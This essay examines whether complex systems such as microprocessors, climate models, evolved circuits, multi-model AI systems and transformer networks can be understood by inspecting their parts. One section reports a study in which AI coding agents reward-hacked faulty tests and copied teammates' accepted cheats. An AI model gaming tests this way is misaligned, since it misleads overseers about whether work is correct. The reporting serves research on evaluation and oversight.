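| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip's total.) A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 were Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which any game can use. A transistor might matter to only one game because the other two do not need its operation while starting up. The 1,565 transistors in the top row are not necessarily spare parts either. Jamming one of them might cause a failure after the first image, or another part might be compensating for it.

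Jonas and Kording then tried six more methods from neuroscience. On the chip, a register stores one number, the accumulator is the register that receives the results of arithmetic, and the decoder turns each instruction into signals that control the rest of the chip.

| Method | What it found | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", including some that store data and some that invert signals | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how it computes |
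| Comparing how often a transistor switches on with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that seemed tuned to brightness | None of the five examples had a direct role in setting the brightness |
| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak correlations between most pairs | The transistors were not independent, and assuming so gave very bad predictions for larger groups |
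| Averaging activity over small regions | Rhythms that looked much like those of a brain | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | Influence from the decoder to the registers, and from the registers to the accumulator | The method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
| Summarising the activity of all the transistors as six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

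Several of these findings are true. Jonas and Kording had already published the wiring analysis in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), where they emphasised that computer architects would recognise the types. In 2017 they called the same result "superficially impressive". Both descriptions are fair, because the method correctly sorted transistors by what they do locally but did not show what larger parts they belong to. The bigger difficulty is that Jonas and Kording could tell the true findings from the false ones only because they already knew how the chip works. Brain researchers get the same kinds of results without a known answer to check them against.

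### Levels of description

Engineers understand the 6502 by describing it at several levels. A few transistors form a logic gate, such as a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. A few gates form a one-bit adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit. Eight of these in a row can add any two numbers from 0 to 255. This larger adder belongs to the arithmetic logic unit, the part of the processor that calculates. The processor as a whole repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out.

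This works because someone explaining one level needs to know only what the parts on the level below do, not how they do it. A one-bit adder has three input digits, so a table with eight rows describes its behaviour completely. A similar table for the eight-bit adder, which has 17 input digits, would need 131,072 rows. An engineer needs only the eight-row table and the fact that each one-bit adder passes its carry to the next.

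The large decision tree may have no such levels. If no group of its nodes does a job that anyone can name, there is nothing to describe between a single node and the whole tree. This is why a chip with billions of transistors can be easier to understand than a tree with 100,000 nodes.

Levels also explain why the ablation study went wrong. It connected single transistors directly to whole games and skipped the levels in between. The games' instructions are stored in memory separate from the chip, so Donkey Kong cannot be found among the chip's transistors.

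Jonas and Kording also mention the levels that the neuroscientist David Marr described in 1982, which correspond to questions about a system rather than to the sizes of its parts. Marr asked what problem the system solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. A complete wiring diagram mainly helps answer the last question.

### Whether the machine or the methods failed

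Jonas and Kording thought neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the methods the field was using, and they suggested improvements. Researchers could control exactly which instructions the chip was running during an ablation, so that each test involved only one operation. They could also look for hierarchy or compare several processors. Better theory would help most obviously, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

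The study divided neuroscientists. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented it at a workshop, some of the audience said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison misleading. Brains respond variably, have backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn, so he saw no reason to expect methods for studying brains to work on chips.

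Most of these differences make brains harder to study than chips, which strengthens Jonas and Kording's case. For instance, removing one part at a time reveals less when there are backup circuits. Sejnowski's better objection was that a processor can run any program, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". An area of the brain can specialise in recognising faces, but no transistor could specialise in Donkey Kong, so the ablation study tested for a kind of specialisation that the chip could not have.

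The best evidence that the chip was not to blame comes from engineers who work out what unfamiliar chips do, often to check them for hidden flaws or sabotage. They also start from a wiring diagram, which they call a "sea of gates". Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers from this field and described the clues that engineers use:

- Gates in the same module usually have more connections to one another than to gates outside it.
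- All the digits of a number usually go through the same operation, so the gates around each digit look alike and often share a control signal.
- A chain of carried digits suggests arithmetic.
- A loop suggests a register that keeps track of which step the chip has reached, because the next step depends on the current one.

An engineer who suspects that a group of gates is an adder can prove it mathematically. With such techniques, *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) identified the arithmetic logic unit of a simple eight-bit microprocessor, one of the parts that Jonas and Kording's analyses never revealed.

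The field has not solved the problem, however. In the same 2023 study, on average 54% of the elements in the test designs belonged to modules built around a chain of carries, but the tool recognised the operation of only 29% of those modules. Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all methods assume an error-free wiring diagram, and that experts still have to work out by hand what a recovered design is for. Only 30 sets of tools or data accompanied the 187 papers, and the reviewers could reproduce the key results with only seven of those sets.

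These engineers succeed as often as they do because they know what chips usually contain. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly argues that the 6502 study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs. Such a theory is much harder to develop for brains. *Reverse Engineering the Fly Brain Using FlyCircuit Database* (2024) notes that chip designers reuse known modules, while little is known about the modules of a fly's brain. Its method could only sort similar neurons into 154 groups and combine these into 17 candidate modules.

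Programmers can also recover a higher-level description of a program from its machine code. Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, describes how Chris Lewis used Claude, an AI model, to turn the machine code of a 1999 Nintendo 64 game back into code that people can read. When a computer translates the new code into machine code, the result must match the original exactly. A match proves that the two programs behave identically, but not that the new code is organised as the original programmers organised theirs, since different readable programs can produce the same machine code.

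Other researchers have tried to improve ablation. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) responded to Jonas and Kording by studying a very small network that plays Space Invaders. It has 12 inputs and six outputs, one for each possible action, and averages 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. When the researchers silenced neurons one at a time, output neuron 0 seemed to matter little. But cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection.

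Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average amount a part adds to performance across every order in which the parts could be added one by one. In the water-supply example, whichever of the two backup pumps is added first contributes the full flow and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of half the flow.

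By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the network, and its connection from an input called neuron −4 did harm on average. The network's activity showed why. Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing. Neuron −4 excites it, and neuron 0 inhibits itself through a connection to itself. Without this self-connection, the network outputs "do nothing" too often and the player freezes. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well lets the player move again, and removing neuron 0 does no harm because it removes both connections.

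This comes close to the standard that *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes for understanding a system. The paper emphasises minimal interventions so that replacing the system with another that behaves as desired does not count as understanding it. Fakhar and Hilgetag could explain how cutting one more connection repaired the damaged network, which Lazebnik's biologists could not have done for a badly tuned radio.

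But the Shapley values alone did not provide the explanation. As Fakhar and Hilgetag stress, a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. They found the mechanism by following the activity of a few neurons, and they knew from the start which action each output represented. An exact calculation for the 6502 would also have to cover every combination of its 3,510 transistors, and the number of combinations has more than a thousand digits. Researchers can estimate the values from a sample of combinations, but even a perfect ranking of the transistors would not show that some of them form an adder.

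## Why systems built from modules can lose their modularity

Engineers can find an adder in an unfamiliar chip because a designer put one there and it still works as a separate unit when the chip is running. A system is modular in design if its designers divided it into parts, each with its own boundary and job. It is modular in operation if the parts affect one another only through a few known connections while the system runs. A system can be modular in design without being modular in operation. For example, the plans for a block of flats show a separate bathroom in each flat, but if the shared supply pipe is too narrow, flushing a toilet on the first floor can scald someone showering on the third.

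In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard (2016) writes that engineers usually split a task among teams, check each team's module separately, and assemble the checked modules into a whole they can trust. Lenhard argues that large computer simulations tend to become less modular because of the methods that make them successful.

### Fuzzy modularity in climate models

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move from box to box. Its core is well-established physics, such as the laws of fluid motion. Many cloud processes are too small for the grid to capture, so modellers represent their combined effect with a simplified formula, called a parameterization, that contains adjustable numbers. Separate modules handle the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land, and each contains many such formulas.

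In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argued that it is "extremely difficult or even impossible" to work out how much each part of a climate model contributes to the model's successes and failures. They called the model's modularity "fuzzy", partly because the modules keep changing one another's inputs while the model runs. If the cloud module lets too little sunlight reach a stretch of ocean, the ocean module cools the water, less of it evaporates, and the cloud module then receives air that is too dry. Running each module alone and combining the results therefore cannot reproduce the simulated climate.

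The modules also depend on one another because modellers test a new formula inside the model they already have and choose settings that suit that model, including its faults.

### Tuning and errors that cancel

Lenhard explains this loss of modularity using a parameter that controls how much moisture the air takes up. The parameter may have no direct physical meaning, because it stands for a mixture of processes that the model does not represent. Modellers therefore choose a value, run the whole model, compare its rainfall or cloud cover with observations, and adjust the value to improve the match. A cloud parameterization typically has more than two dozen parameters, and modellers leave most of the others unchanged while they do this. If another part of the model contains an error, the best-matching value may be one that offsets it.

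On an imaginary planet, for example, clouds reflect 70 units of sunlight and the surface reflects 30, but satellites can measure only the total.

| | Clouds | Surface | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real planet | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Model before tuning | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Model after someone tunes the surface module | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Tuned model after someone corrects the cloud module | 70 | 40 | 110 |

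The tuned model gets the right total from two wrong parts, so correcting the cloud module makes the total worse and looks like a mistake. The tuned model will also be wrong about a different climate. If melting ice halves the light the surface reflects, the real total falls to 85 but the model's falls to 80. The two modules depend on each other only because someone set one to make up for an error in the other. While the model runs, they never affect each other and their contributions add up, so the interaction effect is zero.

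Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013), in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, demonstrated the problem with a real model, CM3. They made two alternative versions with different but plausible cloud settings. According to Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk part five* (2017), they adjusted the average droplet size above which cloud water turns into rain. A higher threshold delays the rain and leaves more cloud.

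| Version | Droplet radius at which rain forms (thousandths of a millimetre) | Simulated warming over the 20th century |
|---|---|---|
| CM3w | 6.0 | 0.57 °C |
| CM3 | 8.2 | 0.22 °C |
| CM3c | 10.6 | Almost none |

The observed warming was between 0.53 and 0.59 °C. All three versions give nearly the same climate for 1981 to 2000, so checking only that period would give little reason to prefer one of them. They differ in how strongly air pollution makes clouds more reflective and longer-lasting, which cools the planet. Golaz and colleagues could tell where the difference in warming came from because they had changed only the cloud settings.

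Tuning can also hold back better theories. A more realistic cloud formula starts at a disadvantage to an older one that modellers have spent years adjusting to fit the rest of the model. Lenhard finds the same problem in quantum chemistry, where formulas with many adjustable numbers made predictions accurate enough for chemists to use, but also made it hard to explain why the predictions succeed.

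### Kludges and a racing engine

The other mechanism Lenhard describes is kludging, which means making a clumsy repair that works well enough for the moment. His everyday example is a family friend who tied up a broken exhaust pipe with a necktie during a night drive across the Alps.

He saw a software version in a laboratory where chemical engineers were simulating an absorption column, a large steel structure used for chemical reactions. Their simulation included a commercial package that people in the field knew to be poor, and the engineers couldn't see its code. They altered their own code until the combination gave the expected results in known cases. The alterations had no theoretical basis and make sense only to someone who knows the package's flaws. If the supplier fixes those flaws, the alterations may cause new errors.

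Kludges accumulate because repairing a program is quicker than redesigning it, and later programmers often add another repair on top. Lenhard quotes the software developers Brian Foote and Joseph Yoder, who call the usual result a "big ball of mud". Lenhard accepts that programmers could prevent this by continually reorganising their code, but thinks deadlines and costs usually stop them.

Lenhard opens his paper with an example from Formula One. In 2014, the Red Bull team had persistent trouble with its Renault engine after a partial software update. The team knew the software was responsible but could not trace the poor performance to a particular setting. It suspected that several settings, each harmless by itself, were interacting.

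Renault's account of that year's first test supports part of this story. In Adam Cooper F1's *Rob White Q&A* (2014), Renault's deputy managing director said that no single component had caused the trouble. Problems with the turbocharger controls had affected the engine management systems, which had led to mechanical failures. Renault had run the engine on a test bench in a similar configuration with few problems, but the differences between the bench and the car were "bigger than we expected".

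But White also said that Renault generally understood the individual issues. In a later interview on Formula One's website, also titled *Rob White Q&A*, he said that a software update had removed some of the bugs. The case shows that parts can pass a bench test and still fail together, though engineers may still be able to find out why.

### Whether researchers can trace a climate model's errors

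O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that climate scientists regularly trace errors to particular parts of their models. Lenhard and Winsberg drew their evidence mainly from projects that compared many models from different institutions. O'Loughlin points out that these models differed in many ways and that no one knew all of them well, which could explain the failures to trace errors even if each model's code was manageable.

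One of O'Loughlin's examples of success is a 1995 study by Peter Gleckler and colleagues. They examined 15 atmospheric models that had all used observed sea temperatures, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They used the heat passing through the sea surface in each model to calculate how much heat the oceans would have to carry towards the poles. In some models, heat flowed north across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction.
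2. They suspected the clouds, because earlier work had shown that models disagreed about how clouds affect sunlight and heat.
3. They compared the effect of clouds in the models with observations. The two differed, and the strength of the cloud effect was correlated with the flow of heat through the sea surface.
4. They replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones and repeated the calculation. The heat in the Southern Hemisphere no longer flowed the wrong way.

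This is good evidence that the simulated clouds caused the error. Gleckler and colleagues could make the substitution because the effect of clouds on radiation is a physical quantity that other scientists had measured. But they didn't identify the faulty formula in each model. They also corrected the heat calculation without rerunning the models, so the test left out any response from the other modules.

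In another of O'Loughlin's examples, scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States wanted to know why their model became too warm when they gave it new emissions data. These scientists did rerun their model, nearly 300 times in different configurations, and concluded that the parts that produce clouds were the main cause.

In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which was to change only one thing at a time in order to understand cause and effect. This sensible advice can mislead when errors cancel. In the tuned model of the imaginary planet, correcting either module alone makes the total wrong by 10 units, while correcting both leaves it right.

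O'Loughlin's examples refute the claim that nobody can ever trace a climate model's errors, but they don't show that modellers can judge a module separately from the rest of the model. Lenhard wrote in 2016 that the problem "comes in degrees", which brings his view closer to O'Loughlin's.

### A circuit with connections nobody drew

Climate modellers begin with modules, but in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) let a computer program design a circuit without requiring it to use modules. He used a reconfigurable chip, in which settings in memory determine what each cell does and how the cells connect. The circuit had to distinguish between tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

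The program could use 100 cells but no clock. This made the task hard, because each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, while a single cycle of either tone lasts tens of thousands of times longer. The program started with 50 random designs, tried each on the real chip and scored how differently it responded to the two tones. It made each new generation by combining designs, choosing those with higher scores more often, and adding a few random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit had no visible faults.

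Thompson then searched for cells that the circuit did not need by holding as many cell outputs constant as he could without harming performance. The circuit needed only 32 cells, but some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing some of the unconnected cells caused only small faults, such as brief unwanted pulses, but fixing the function of another did severe damage, even though no other cell used its result.

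Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Later analysis showed that the cells lie beside or along signal paths whose exact delays matter, but the physical effect the circuit uses to time the tones remained unexplained. The circuit's score also fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another area of the same chip, and it made errors when the chip was much hotter or colder than during the experiment.

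Human designers avoid such problems by dividing a circuit into parts that they can understand separately and restricting how the parts interact. Thompson's program scored only the final output, so it did not penalize side effects. A complete diagram of the intended connections therefore leaves out some that the circuit needs. Training also scores a neural network mainly on its output, but the network has no hidden physical links of this kind, because its weights include every connection between its neurons.

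### Software with learned components

Programmers normally keep software modules separate by specifying exactly what each one should do. This is harder with machine learning, which developers use when they can't write down the desired behaviour as rules. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) summarised their experience at Google as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input's values change, for example, retraining may alter the weights the model gives to all its other inputs.

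Separate models can become entangled too. Suppose one team has a model that predicts sales in France. Another team needs predictions for Belgium, so it trains a small model to correct the French one, and a third team builds a correction for Luxembourg on top of that. Improving the French model may then make the other two worse, because they learned to correct its old mistakes.

Sculley and colleagues also warned that when models vote, improving one of them can make the group's decisions worse. Suppose three models each decide whether 100 photographs show a cat, and each is wrong about ten photographs, with no errors in common. The majority is then right every time. If developers replace the first model with one that is wrong about only five photographs, but the second model is also wrong about those five, the majority will be wrong about them too.

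Two systems can influence each other without exchanging data directly. If one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving either one changes what visitors click on, which may change how the other behaves.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured such effects in an image-captioning system. A detector listed words for what it found in the image. A language model, which had no access to the image, turned the words into 500 possible captions, and a ranker chose the best one. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a teddy bear wearing glasses a low probability and mentioned a person instead.

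To find out which component most needed improvement, Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct the output of one component at a time. They fed the corrected output into the rest of the system and asked workers to rate the new captions. Correcting the detector's output improved the results by 18%, correcting the language model's by 3% and correcting the ranker's by 27%. The designers had assumed improving the detector would help more than improving the ranker.

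This method lets developers identify the component responsible for a success or an error. It works because the components exchange words and captions, which people can read and correct, and because information flows in only one direction. Nushi and colleagues could also test fixes in combination, which can reveal fixes that improve the result only when made together.

### Systems of several AI models

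In more recent systems, the components may be large language models. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines a compound AI system as one that uses multiple interacting components to handle tasks. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a medical system whose developers chose the best available component for each job. The components scored well, but the system's diagnoses were poor. The researchers analysed errors across 1,190 test cases and blamed a breakdown in the flow of information between components. The study's models are now out of date, so the size of the problem may have changed.

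*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives a more encouraging account, based on a large company's twelve months of running systems with several models. Measuring each model's speed and error rate separately failed to reveal problems in the whole system. In one case, three models took 150, 30 and 20 seconds to start, but the system took about 180 seconds because one model had to produce a result before another could respond. Once engineers know that order, they can explain the delay by simple addition, so the system was complicated rather than complex in that respect. The engineers also found that replacing one model at a time in the running system was a very effective way to improve it.

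Developers can check a new component before installing it, but these checks are imperfect. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which uses AI agents with physical bodies as its case study, compatibility checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 sound ones. Faulty upgrades installed without checks sometimes raised the success rate and sometimes lowered it. *Optimas* (2025) proposes giving each component its own score and adjusting the scores so that improving a component also improves the whole system. Developers can then improve components while running the entire system less often.

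### Agents that cheat when others do

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when AI agents see one another's work. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task largely on its own, using tools such as a program that runs code. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, each a separate session of a model.

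Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which a correct program would fail. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file that showed its teammates' earlier code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

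Agents working in a team saw a teammate's example, but their instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty file and no such sentence. The example still had a large effect of its own. In an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the file, the first one raised cheating from 44% to 96%. It also raised cheating from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra.

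Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents who then saw them, 59 also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both signals permission and shows agents a method that works. Both explanations are plausible, because agents copied the same code more often when it was labeled "accepted" but still copied it when it was labeled "rejected".

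Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' previous code without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. The share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

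When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks begin in ordinary use.

A person could read all the code, labels and messages these agents exchanged, and the models' weights never changed. Even so, someone who tested gpt-5.6-luna agents only in isolation would have expected about 7% of them to cheat. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. Many of the experiments did this by giving an agent a file with a planted cheat, so testers can discover the tendency to copy cheats by studying one agent at a time, if they think to include such a file. To predict how far a cheat will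 spread, they would also need to know which agents see one another's work.

### When inspecting the modules is enough

Inspecting modules separately works best when they have narrow interfaces, meaning that they affect one another only through a few known channels, such as the carry between two adders. Thompson's circuit had channels missing from its diagram. Software can also have undocumented channels, for example when one team uses another team's model without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions to prevent this.

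Engineers also need to test each module under the conditions it will meet in the system. They can test a one-bit adder on every possible input, but they can't test an AI agent on every possible text, so they must choose examples, including the kinds of message that other agents will send. Renault's bench tests gave false reassurance because the conditions in the car were too different.

When developers tune modules together, one module's settings may work only because they offset errors in another, which makes tests of individual modules less reliable. Developers can avoid this by tuning each module to match measurements of its own output, as climate scientists can do when they have separate observations of clouds. If other modules already depend on a module's output, Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed copy of that output until developers have checked the new version. The old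 copy may become outdated, and maintaining several versions costs money.

Feedback must also be weak, and a simple calculation shows how weak. Suppose a module makes an error of size *e*, and a fraction *g* of any error comes back to the module each time it travels around a loop. If *g* is less than 1, the total error is

*e* + *ge* + *g*²*e* + … = *e* / (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.1, the total is about 1.1*e*, so testing the module alone gives nearly the right answer. If *g* is 0.9, the total is 10*e*, and the same test misses nine-tenths of the error. If *g* is 1 or more, the error keeps growing until something else limits it. A system with strong feedback can still be explained by its parts, as Watt's governor shows, but investigators have to measure the loop as well as the modules.

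## What the parts of a trained neural network are

Nobody decides what each part of a neural network will do before training it, so researchers have to find its modules before they can inspect them. The obvious candidates are the units that engineers build networks from. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer reads these lists and adds something to them. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each contains several attention heads that do this in parallel. MLP layers sit between the attention layers, contain ordinary neurons, and process each token separately.

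*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains why neurons, attention heads and layers don't make good parts. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In*, for example, described a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so anyone who labeled it "cat" would misread it whenever a car appeared. A transistor in the 6502, by contrast, does the same simple thing whichever game is running. Attention heads have the same problem as neurons. A whole layer is too coarse a unit, yet a single representation may also span several layers.

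### Superposition

The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than a network has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Suppose a tiny network has only two neurons but has to represent three features: that a text is in French, that it is about cookery, and that it is about chess. It can do this by spacing the three directions 120 degrees apart:

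- French = (1, 0)
- cookery = (−0.5, 0.87)
- chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither neuron stands for one subject. The first has an activation of 1 for French and −0.5 for both cookery and chess, so its activation doesn't distinguish the last two. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adding the results. For a French text, this gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. If the layer then replaces negative values with zero, as many neurons do, all three readings are correct.

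| Text | Activations | French | Cookery | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A French recipe | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A French recipe for a chess club | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their directions cancel and every reading is 0. The interaction effect of French and cookery on the French reading is 0.5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.5, but it appears only when the two occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, an active feature is alone 98% of the time. If each is present in 30% of texts, the figure falls to 49%. Whether the features can be studied separately therefore depends on the texts as well as the network.

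Real networks have thousands of dimensions, so the packing does much less damage. Two directions chosen at random in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the example. But if 100 such features are active at once, their overlaps typically combine to disturb any one reading by about 0.3.

Anthropic's research index, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists a 2022 study that used toy networks to explain how neurons come to mix concepts in this way. It is less certain that large models work like these toy networks. Sharkey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally true or merely useful, and that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

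### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that don't line up with neurons, researchers need a way to find them. The most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ, usually many more than there are neurons, and rebuilds each activation *x* from them:

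*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *f* is the strength of one feature and is never negative. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most strengths at zero, and *λ* sets the balance between the two.

The two-neuron network shows why the penalty helps. An autoencoder whose dictionary contains the three true directions can rebuild a cookery text from one feature of strength 1. If its dictionary contained the neurons' own directions and their opposites instead, it would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37, so training favours the true directions. However, if nearly all the French texts were recipes, the dictionary with the lowest penalty would contain a single "French recipe" direction, with a penalty of 1, rather than separate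 French and cookery directions, with a penalty of 2. Sharkey and colleagues list problems of this kind among their reasons for doubting that the sparsest description is always the most understandable.

Autoencoders find many features that people can label. Sharkey and colleagues describe one that tracked whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the test's official labels did. But their dictionaries of features leave a lot out. When OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. Other researchers could predict much of the missing part from the original activations, so it is not just noise. A bigger dictionary reduces the error, but in the extreme case it would have one entry for every piece of data and explain nothing.

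In 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that researchers train directly on the activations using labelled examples. One possible reason is that a dictionary may lack the feature someone needs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one.

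A probe can find only concepts that researchers already have in mind, and it doesn't show whether the network uses them. The DeepMind result is therefore stronger evidence against using autoencoders to detect known concepts than against using them to discover unexpected parts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes autoencoders as a valuable tool.

### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method for tracing these connections. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. It has five steps:

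1. Researchers train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what the MLP layers do instead of merely rebuilding activations. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
2. They substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers, which gives a replacement model made of features instead of neurons.
3. For one chosen prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference between the two models. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed.
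4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, then remove the weakest contributions and group similar features.
5. They suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

If *y*ₗ is the output of the MLP layer at level *l* and *ŷ*ₗ is the transcoder's imitation of it, training minimises

Σₗ ‖*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ‖² + *λ* Σᵢ tanh(*c* *w*ᵢ *a*ᵢ)

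where *a*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, *w*ᵢ is the size of its output weights and *c* is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts the features in use.

Fixing the attention patterns makes step 4 simple arithmetic. Feature *s* contributes *a*ₛ times the weight between *s* and *t* to a later feature *t*, and the total input to *t* is the sum of all such contributions. This simplification applies only to that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the replacement behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because the error terms are different for every input.

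Lindsey and colleagues prompted Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it output "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated in parallel. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model output "Sacramento".

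They also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, though the transcoder may have missed such features in the rest.

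The error terms leave gaps in these accounts, because researchers can't interpret them or trace them back to anything earlier in the graph. Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In one test, given the N, a model completed the initials of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". The graph showed clear paths from the other three words but almost nothing from "National", which Ameisen and colleagues suspect mainly influenced where the model's attention went. Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a way to add explanations of attention to the graphs.

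The replacement model may also reach the right answer by a different route. In the original model, one feature may activate a second, which activates a third. A replacement feature that can write to every later layer may skip the middle step, and the sparsity penalty rewards this because fewer features are active. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows this happening in a toy network with a known circuit. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible real case, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other in a model built with a separate transcoder for each layer but not in the cross-layer version. Step 5 is essential because of this problem. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, the strength of a connection in the graph predicted fairly well how much suppressing one feature would affect another, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they compared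 the replacement and original models as a whole, the effects of a change matched well one layer later and then diverged more with each layer.

### Splitting the weights

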